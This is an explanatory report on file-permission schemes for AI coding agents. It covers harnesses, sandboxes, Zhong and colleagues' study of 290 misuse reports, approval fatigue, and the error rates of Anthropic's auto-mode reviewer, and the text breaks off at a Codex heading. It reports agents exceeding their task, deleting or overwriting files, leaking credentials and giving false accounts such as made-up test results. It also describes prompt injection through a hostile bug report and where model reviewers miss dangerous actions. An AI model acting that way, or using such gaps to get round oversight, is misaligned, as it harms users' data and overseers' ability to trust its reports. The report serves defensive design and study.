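# Progressive File Permissions for AI Agents

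## How AI agents reach files and who decides what they may open

Progressive file permission controls which files an AI agent can open on someone's computer. The agent starts with access to a small part of the disk, usually the folder it is working in, and gains access to more when the task requires it and the user agrees. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command shell. Most agents that people run on their own machines today are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They have millions of users and work on the same disks that hold those users' passwords and private documents.

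### From a request to the disk

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in the folder of a project written in Rust, starts an agent there and types "fix the failing build". That folder is the project directory. A session is the agent's run from the request until the work ends.

The model takes in text and produces text, usually on a company's servers, so it cannot open a file itself. A program called the harness connects it to the programmer's computer. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as reading `src/main.rs`. The harness runs the call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition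 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which gave progressive permission its name.

Agents reach files through two kinds of tools. One kind, built-in file tools, does a fixed set of jobs. In Claude Code, Read opens a file, Edit changes one, Grep searches the contents of files and Glob finds files by name. The harness runs these tools in its own code, so it has the exact path before anything happens. It can check the path against a rule, refuse the call or prompt the user.

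The shell tool takes a line of text and runs it as a command, as if the programmer had typed it. To find out why the build fails, the agent has to run `cargo build` (Cargo is Rust's build program). The harness receives only those two words, and none of the file accesses that follow pass through it. Cargo reads the source files, opens its cache of downloaded packages in the user's home folder, and runs any build scripts included in those packages. A build script is an ordinary program and can open whatever its author wrote it to open.

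Harness makers have only partly closed this gap. Claude Code's file rules also cover some shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, but Anthropic warns that they do not cover a Python or Node script that opens files itself. It also says that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. A sentence in the prompt such as "never read my keys" affects what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

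### Whose rights the agent uses

For decades, operating systems have controlled access to files mainly to protect users from one another. Each file has an owner and a record of who may read or change it. A program carries the identity of the account that started it, and the system checks that identity against the file's record.

A local agent normally runs under the user's own account, and so does every command it starts. If a build script started by the agent opens the programmer's SSH key, a small file that lets its holder log in to other computers, the operating system treats this as the programmer opening their own file. It allows the access because it has no separate record of the agent. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks before its file tools leave the project directory, but Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt, and that an approved shell command "can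 still write anywhere your user account can". The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* gives the same warning about university data and authentication keys.

Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, and the harness is like the kernel, the core program that all others must go through to reach the disk. A kernel runs with higher privileges than the programs it controls. The four agents they examined lacked this protection, because they controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. These agents were general assistants of the OpenClaw family, not coding agents.

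A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, which restores some of the missing separation. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and Anthropic notes that it covers only shell commands, not the built-in file tools.

### Least privilege, and why an agent's needs are hard to list

The usual standard for how much access a program should have comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

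Two of their other principles apply directly to agents. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a scheme tends to produce a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden files tends to allow access unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Built-in file tools can do this, but a harness that is given only the command `cargo build` can't check each file the build opens.

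Least privilege is easier to apply to a conventional program because the files it needs can be known in advance. A spell-checker, for example, needs its dictionary and the document. An instruction to an agent such as "Fix the failing build" does not identify a set of files. The fault may lie in the source code, a stale package in the cache, a settings file in the home folder or a system library, and what the agent finds in one place changes what it opens next. Zhong and colleagues, who collected public reports of agents misusing files, observe that legitimate work also leads outside the project: programs read the user's settings, package managers write to shared folders, and people work across several directories at once. Asking the agent to list the files beforehand helps little, because it has not yet investigated the fault. If the list omits a needed file, the build stops, and a list long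 enough to prevent this may well include the SSH key.

The alternative is to let permissions change while the agent works. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this much harder than writing down a fixed policy, especially when running programs request the changes. An agent that could edit its own permissions would have no effective limit, so designers must check whether a program can open a file, whether it can change the rule for that file, and whether it can change the rule about who can change rules.

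### Three ways to grant access

Blanket access lets the agent reach everything the user can from the start, without asking again. Claude Code offers this in its `bypassPermissions` mode, which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* recommends only inside containers or virtual machines, where the agent can do no damage. Developers call blanket access "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

With per-action prompting, the user must approve each command or edit before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for running a project's tests shows the command `npm test` and offers four options: approve it, approve it and stop asking about commands that begin the same way, switch to automatic review, or refuse. Reading a file inside the project directory needs no approval. Claude Code now uses automatic review by default, in which a separate reviewer model approves or blocks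 actions in the user's place.

Under progressive permission, an agent starts with narrow file access that widens during the task. When the agent tries to access a file that no rule covers, the system names the file and asks the user for a decision. The user's answer can apply to that access alone or be stored as a standing rule for future accesses, so the user isn't asked again. Zhong and colleagues built this scheme into YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the disk, so that it can prompt the user about file access by any program the agent starts.

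Suppose one of the downloaded packages is hostile, and its build script tries to copy the programmer's SSH key. Zhong and colleagues use nearly the same example. The table shows three accesses from the same session.

| Access | Blanket access | Per-action prompting | Progressive permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the project directory | Goes through | Reading goes through; an edit brings a question | Goes through |
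| Package cache in the home folder | Goes through | Goes through once the user approves `cargo build` | Brings a question about the cache; the user allows it and can save a rule |
| SSH key in the home folder | Goes through, and the user learns nothing | Goes through on the same approval of `cargo build` | Brings a question about the key; the user can refuse |

Per-action prompting asks the programmer to approve a harmless-looking command, not the files it will open. A single "yes" covers whatever the build does, so the programmer can't allow access to the cache and refuse access to the key. The programmer would have had a fair chance of stopping the agent if it had tried to open the key with its built-in Read tool. Anthropic's *Tools reference* explains that file tools that need no approval inside the project directory still prompt for paths outside it. Claude Code's permissions are therefore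 already progressive in a limited way, but this prompt doesn't protect the key when the build opens it.

Progressive permission closes the second route only if the programmer answers the prompts well. A programmer who responds to the question about the cache by allowing the entire home folder, to avoid further questions, also gives the script access to the SSH key. The path alone doesn't always settle whether to allow access, because some builds legitimately use an SSH key to fetch private packages. A person then has to judge whether this build is one of them. Narrow permissions keep the key safe but lead to more prompts, and people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them.

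### Mistakes and attacks

An agent can do harm while trying to do its job. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell interprets that character as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead.

In prompt injection, by contrast, instructions hidden in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task. While looking into the failing build, the agent might open a bug report on the web in which a stranger has written that the fix requires printing the contents of the SSH key. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, so the stranger's sentence would reach the model alongside the user's request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, class this as a way around authorization,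 because the agent acts on text that has no authority as if it had the user's. Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The hostile build script is also an attack, but it involves no injection, because the agent merely starts ordinary malicious code.

Written instructions to the model ("always check before deleting") prevent some accidents but can fail against attacks. They operate only through the model, as Pirch and colleagues point out, and later text can override them. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975, when they declined to count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. A file permission meant to withstand injection therefore has to be enforced outside the model and hold whichever command tries to access the file.

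### Changes and disclosures

The last distinction is between modifying information without authorization and releasing it without authorization. Saltzer and Schroeder listed these as separate violations, and with agents, the two need to be handled differently after they occur.

If the agent ruins a source file, the programmer can restore it if an earlier version survives in a version-control system such as Git, in a backup, or through staging, which keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Disclosure can't be reversed because, as Zhong and colleagues note, an agent that has read a secret cannot unread it. When the model runs on a provider's servers, a file's contents leave the machine as soon as the harness passes the result back. An agent under an attacker's influence can then send them elsewhere, so Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits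 must be used together. The programmer can cancel and replace a stolen SSH key, but only after learning of the theft, and has no way to cancel the contents of a leaked medical letter.

Many changes can therefore go ahead and be reviewed later, while sensitive reads need a decision beforehand. Claude Code's Manual mode does the opposite within the project directory, where reads are allowed without asking and edits require approval. That is reasonable if the project contains no secrets, but many projects keep passwords and access keys in a file named `.env`.

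Even a reversible change can lead to a disclosure if the user is slow to undo it. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, the hostile script also alters the programmer's shell configuration, a file of commands that runs whenever a new terminal opens. If the change reaches the real file and is still there when the programmer next opens a terminal, the added commands run outside the agent's session with the programmer's full rights and can read the key.

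## Blanket access and fixed limits: what the misuse reports show

At SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference, Zhong and colleagues presented the first systematic study of agents damaging or exposing files. They collected 290 public reports dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, where many harness makers take bug reports. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's register of software flaws (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, with Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) accounting for more than half of them. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

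Many of the reports describe no actual damage. Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents, which caused confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, flaws with no impact shown yet. Their figures on damage cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, while their figures on causes cover all 290 reports.

The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and settled on definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and kept refining the definitions. In describing their method, they don't report how often they and the agent disagreed, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

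### What happened to the files

Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Each percentage in this part of the study excludes reports that were too unclear to classify. Overwriting includes replacing working source code with placeholders and emptying files. Some deletions erased an entire drive. The leaks exposed SSH credentials, `.env` files and API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access online services.

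In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project directory: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's own files and 13% secrets. One agent tried to fix a missing header, a file that a program needs to compile, and instead removed the entire set of compiling tools. The other 58% of cases stayed inside the project, so even perfectly confining agents to the project directory would not have prevented them.

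Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. These were either total losses (23%), such as personal files with no backup, or partial losses (17%), such as work the programmer had not yet committed to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and the remaining 31% were easy to reverse, for example with a single Git command.

The agent seldom alerted users to the damage. In 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It acknowledged the damage in 21% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the affected user never found out. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved credentials leaking silently.

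### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues traced the reports to failures by the model that chose the action, the harness that ran it and the user who was supposed to review it. One report can count under all three, so the totals add up to 491 for 290 reports, or about 1.7 per report.

| Source of the failure | Reports (of 290) | Forms it took |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); failure to follow the user's instructions (56); prompt injection (21) |
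| Harness | 218 | Guardrail that failed (147); policy too rigid for the work (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80); approval of a prompt that did not show the effect (31) |

The model often acted wrongly because it misread the task. In 76 reports, it pursued a different goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted archived. In 50, it understood the task but did more than the user asked. For example, one user asked for a file in the project, and the agent searched the whole home folder. Another 27 reports involved clumsy use of a tool, like the attempt to delete a file named "~".

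Instructions failed in two ways. The model ignored them in 38 reports, and in 28 they had dropped out of its context because a harness compacts a long session to make room for more text. A better model alone would not solve the second problem, since the instruction is no longer in the context.

Prompt injection appears in only 21 reports, about 7% of the total. Most of the recorded model failures were mistakes the model made while working for the user rather than attacks. But victims are less likely to notice an attack than a mistake, so the true share may be higher.

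One case shows how the causes combine. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, wanted the agent to clear out duplicate files. Cursor's delete protection had no setting for that job, and the user turned it off altogether. The agent later deleted 90% of the project, far more than the duplicates. A change at any of these three points would probably have saved the files.

The overlap also means that better harnesses would not necessarily have prevented three quarters of the trouble. The harness total may be high partly because people who write on a harness's GitHub page are there to report its faults. The 83 weaknesses also count towards the causes, although nobody had shown that they did harm.

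### Why the reports give no rate of harm

The study has no count of the sessions that agents ran over those two years, so its 158 incidents don't show how likely a session is to end badly. The totals for each product also don't show which is safer, because Claude Code's 97 reports and Gemini's 32 may reflect how many people use each one and how openly its maker handles bug reports.

The sample probably also distorts how common each kind of harm appears. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, which would inflate the unrecoverable share. Leaks are likely under-reported, because users cannot report a theft they never discover. The reports also stop in March 2026, and makers have since released new models and changed their defaults.

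The reports do show that particular failures happen in real products. For example, 77 reports describe an agent getting around a file rule through the shell, so a designer can test whether a new scheme closes that gap. Zhong and colleagues drew up these categories while designing a filesystem to address them, and another team might have divided the causes differently, but the individual cases would be the same.

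### Fixed limits in six harnesses

Most harnesses restrict the agent with rules written before the session began. These rules take three forms: path policies on the built-in file tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. Zhong and colleagues compared them in six harnesses in the spring of 2026.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default command filter | Sandbox |
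|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 rules | Off until the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 rules | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 rules | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
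| Copilot in VS Code | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 rules | Off until the user turns it on |

Agent makers disagree about the right limit. When an agent tries to read a settings file in the home folder with its file tool, Cursor allows it; Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode ask the user; and Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse.

**Path policies** are too loose because they don't cover programs that the agent starts through the shell, such as `cargo build`. They can also be too loose for the files they do cover. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allow every write inside the project, and with that access, agents have overwritten credential files, altered the editor's security settings and discarded uncommitted work. Path policies can also be too strict. If the harness refuses everything outside the project, the agent can't use its file tools to correct a faulty setting in the home folder, even when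 that setting broke the build.

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. Copilot's default rules take up 5,600 lines of code and Codex's take up 4,700. Adding rules doesn't fix the basic weakness, which is that the filter checks only a command's text and not its effect. A filter that allows `cargo build` allows it even when the packages are hostile. Different commands can also have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. Command filters were a contributing factor in 52 reports. They also block harmless work. For example, a user who forbids `git` to protect uncommitted changes also prevents the agent from looking up when a bug first appeared.

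A sandbox comes closer to controlling a command's effects, because its limits hold however the command is written. But it is hard to decide where those limits should be. In the 41 reports that involve a poor fit, sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to the graphics processor. They also did not stop agents from deleting project files they had permission to write or leaking credentials that the sandbox shared with them.

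When a command fails in the sandbox, Codex and Cursor offer to run it again outside. Suppose the sandbox in the Rust example hides the home folder, so the build fails because it can't open its package cache. Most sandboxes set their boundary at launch and can't add the cache while the agent is working, so the harness offers to run `cargo build` without the sandbox. The programmer agrees, since the build clearly needs more access and there is no way to open only the cache folder. The hostile script then runs with the programmer's full rights and can read the SSH key. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

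### The case for blanket access

Given these frustrations, a user who grants everything at the start isn't necessarily careless. An agent with blanket access can work through the night without waiting for an answer. It never abandons a build because a rule hides the package cache, and the user doesn't have to learn a pattern language to fix the rule. According to Zhong and colleagues, people who turn prompts off accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session. Since the rate of harm is unknown, their judgment may be right. Someone who has run many sessions without trouble has some evidence that the risk is low, but little evidence about rare disasters or silent leaks.

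The argument is strongest on a disposable machine. In a container or virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project, the worst an agent can do to the files is ruin the copy. A separate computer serves the same purpose. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, some people run agents on dedicated machines, which helped cause Mac Mini shortages in 2026.

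A spare machine is disposable only if its contents are, however. An agent that publishes code needs a credential to do so, and that credential gives a thief the same access whether it is stolen from a spare computer or the main one. The source code may also be confidential. The approach suits programming better than personal assistance, because a programmer can copy a project to an empty machine, but an assistant that answers messages and sorts documents needs the user's own.

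### Apple's change to Full Disk Access

Personal assistants of that sort led Apple to reconsider blanket access on the Mac. macOS normally restricts an app's access to other apps' data, with separate switches for folders such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads. Full Disk Access lifts these restrictions all at once. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, lists what it opens: mail, messages, Safari data, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. The user has to grant an app this permission in System Settings.

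Apple announced on 2 October 2026 that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action". In the statement, which No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reproduces in full, Apple said that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work, but that some developers were using it to expose everything on a system without the user's full understanding. In communication apps, it wrote, this could also compromise the people the user is talking to. Apple said the change was urgent partly because the risks "will grow substantially" as AI agents become more capable and autonomous.

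The agents Apple had in mind were already popular. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reported that more than 35 million people were using OpenAI's agent tools, up from 10 million in July. In August, OpenAI had added an optional feature that requires Full Disk Access and lets ChatGPT read and send a Mac user's text messages. A dispute over Muse, Meta's agent, had also broken out shortly before Apple's announcement, which named neither OpenAI nor Meta. The technology columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read his messages although he believed he had refused permission. Meta replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connection.

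The new controls, described in Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), arrived on 16 November in the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the list, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant everything, the user must choose "Bypass System Protections", click a red button for each type of data at risk, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm. Users can also make apps ask each time they need access, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Developers of backup apps can apply for an exemption that keeps the old process. Existing permissions remain valid, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it.

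Tsai, who develops Mac apps, had argued in October that many apps ask for Full Disk Access because Apple provides nothing narrower that works. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), Tsai gives the example of SpamSieve, an email filter that needs the user's mail but also receives access to messages and browsing history. The second beta addressed only part of this complaint. An app still couldn't specify which folders it needed or check which ones the user had allowed, and there was no read-only option. Tsai also quotes a more favourable view from the commentator John Gruber, who thought the changes gave users more control.

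Apple has continued to revise the design. In the third beta, when the user goes to add an app, the system shows which apps have recently asked for access, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. The final release is expected in December. Private Folders, another feature, lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. This partly meets Tsai's objection and brings macOS closer to progressive permission. Access to one folder can still expose a lot of data, however. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) reports that the feature tells users how many emails they could be exposing, which may be thousands when the agent needs only one.

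## Approving each action, by a person or by a model

Until August 2026, a new Claude Code session asked the user before writing files or running shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, called this a safe default but noted that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. The default is safe only if users can tell from a prompt what a command will do and still read the prompts after answering dozens of them.

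### What a prompt shows

Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, an example from Zhong and colleagues. By convention, `setup.py` builds or installs a Python package. The prompt shows the user that command, but the user needs to know which files the script will read, change or delete, and whether it will send anything over the network. To find out, the user would have to read `setup.py` and every other file it loads, and check again whenever the agent edits one of them.

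Prompts for file edits don't have this problem, because the tool call contains the new text and the harness can display it. For shell commands, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, the "clean" step deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. The command is identical in both, so the user can't tell from reading it which files it will delete.

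Studies of Android permissions, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews, also found that people paid limited attention to requests and often did not understand them. The paper adds that an agent's request can be harder to judge than a phone app's because the agent chooses its commands as it works.

### How often people approve

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the most detailed usage figures. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presented for its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic gives no sample or period for either approval rate for prompts, so the difference may not be a real increase.

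A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reader would approve those too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in an internal sample. The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that people do push back when a dialogue describes the work in terms they can judge, although rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one.

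Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules covering an interpreter such as Python or Node, but it doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule allowing all `python3` commands permits almost anything.

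Anthropic found that 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches another Codex session with checks turned off.

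Some of these users may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. Interrupting can stop a bad series of edits, but it can't undo a disclosure the agent has already made.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

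To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

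The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases, and both allowed it in 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
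| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Catching the six additional commands requires a person to answer every prompt.

The testers also helped least with the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people also have trouble recognising the dangerous commands that a model misses. The experiment didn't test how well people do when they see only a few difficult cases, each with the reviewer's concern written next to it.

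People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest available measurement of approval fatigue among users of coding agents. Reducing the number of prompts might bring the refusal rate back to 17%, but people would still approve about 83% of the dangerous commands. Doing much better would require prompts that are easier to judge, or people with more reason to care about their answers.

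The testers had little reason to care, because none of the files were theirs. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the reviewer and published the study in the post that made the reviewer the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or say whether the swap happened at a random moment. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer can reach a high catch rate by blocking too much.

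Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

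### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with the model reviewer, but it doesn't send every action for review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of checks.

The harness first checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. In auto mode, it ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

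Next, the harness allows read-only tools and file edits inside the project directory without review, except edits to a short list of protected paths. Anthropic exempts project edits from review because the user can check them afterwards through version control, but version control doesn't help with uncommitted work.

Reads outside the project directory also go ahead without review. The first time the agent uses a built-in file tool on such a path, the harness asks the user whether to keep allowing these reads. If the user agrees, the harness saves the answer and doesn't ask again. The user can instead block such reads in all future sessions, or refuse only this read and have the harness ask again next time. In the earlier Rust example, the programmer might agree so that the agent can check a settings file in the home folder. This also allows the agent's Read tool to open the SSH key, unless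 a separate rule blocks that file.

All other actions go to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The review has two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower one seldom runs.

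The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. The harness hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also hides tool results, because a web page or file could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

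This protection can leave the reviewer without relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. For some commands, the harness supplies a missing fact. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, it runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there are any.

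When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. In the tester experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, so handing a blocked action to a person could undo much of the protection. A prompt that appears only after repeated refusals may get more attention than frequent routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test that. In a run with no user, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

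Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. The 2 December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code. Users can switch back to manual approval, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

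### What the reviewer gets wrong

Before the March release, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Anthropic calls an action overeager when it goes beyond what the user's task called for.

| Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
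| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. A rate of 0.4% is about one needless block in 250 tool calls. The agent can usually recover by trying something else, so these blocks do little harm. The 17% is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

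In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which contains proposed code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, but the reviewer sometimes treated such a request as consent. It also sometimes treated an earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change worth its side effects.

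A person has the advantage over a model reviewer of knowing what they meant by "clean up". This probably helped little in the tester experiment, where the dangerous command replaced the text of an unrelated prompt and no tester had asked for anything like it. Anthropic called the model reviewer a substantial improvement for someone who had been running the agent without checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

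Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had held back, the reviewer then missed 7%, down from 12%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

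*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test focused on consent. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. The requests cover four tasks: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and removing stored files. Within each task, the researchers varied how specific the wording was, how many items the request could apply to and how much was at stake. The wording ranged from an order to cancel one named job to a remark that some stale jobs "could use attention".

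For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change. They ran the requests in isolated containers in spring 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with auto mode on, and the agent took 253 actions that changed something. A second model judged whether each action stayed within the limits, and a human who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (115 of 142). It doesn't send some categories of action for review. Among the 160 actions that were reviewed, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. More specific wording didn't clearly improve the results. When more was at stake, the share of unsafe actions that auto mode allowed fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared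 with 29.7% with no checks.

These rates are much worse than Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Their test puts permitted and forbidden items side by side in every task, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. Their tasks were also artificial, the researchers ran each request only once, and Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the reviewer. The result does show that a reviewer with a low error rate in ordinary work can have a high one when instructions are vague.

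How much this matters depends on how often users give vague instructions and what agents do with them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026), a follow-up study, tested agents on incomplete instructions for managing software systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one limit on what the agent should have touched. Users could write clearer limits before the work starts, an approach that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares with prompts during the task.

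### Codex's auto-review

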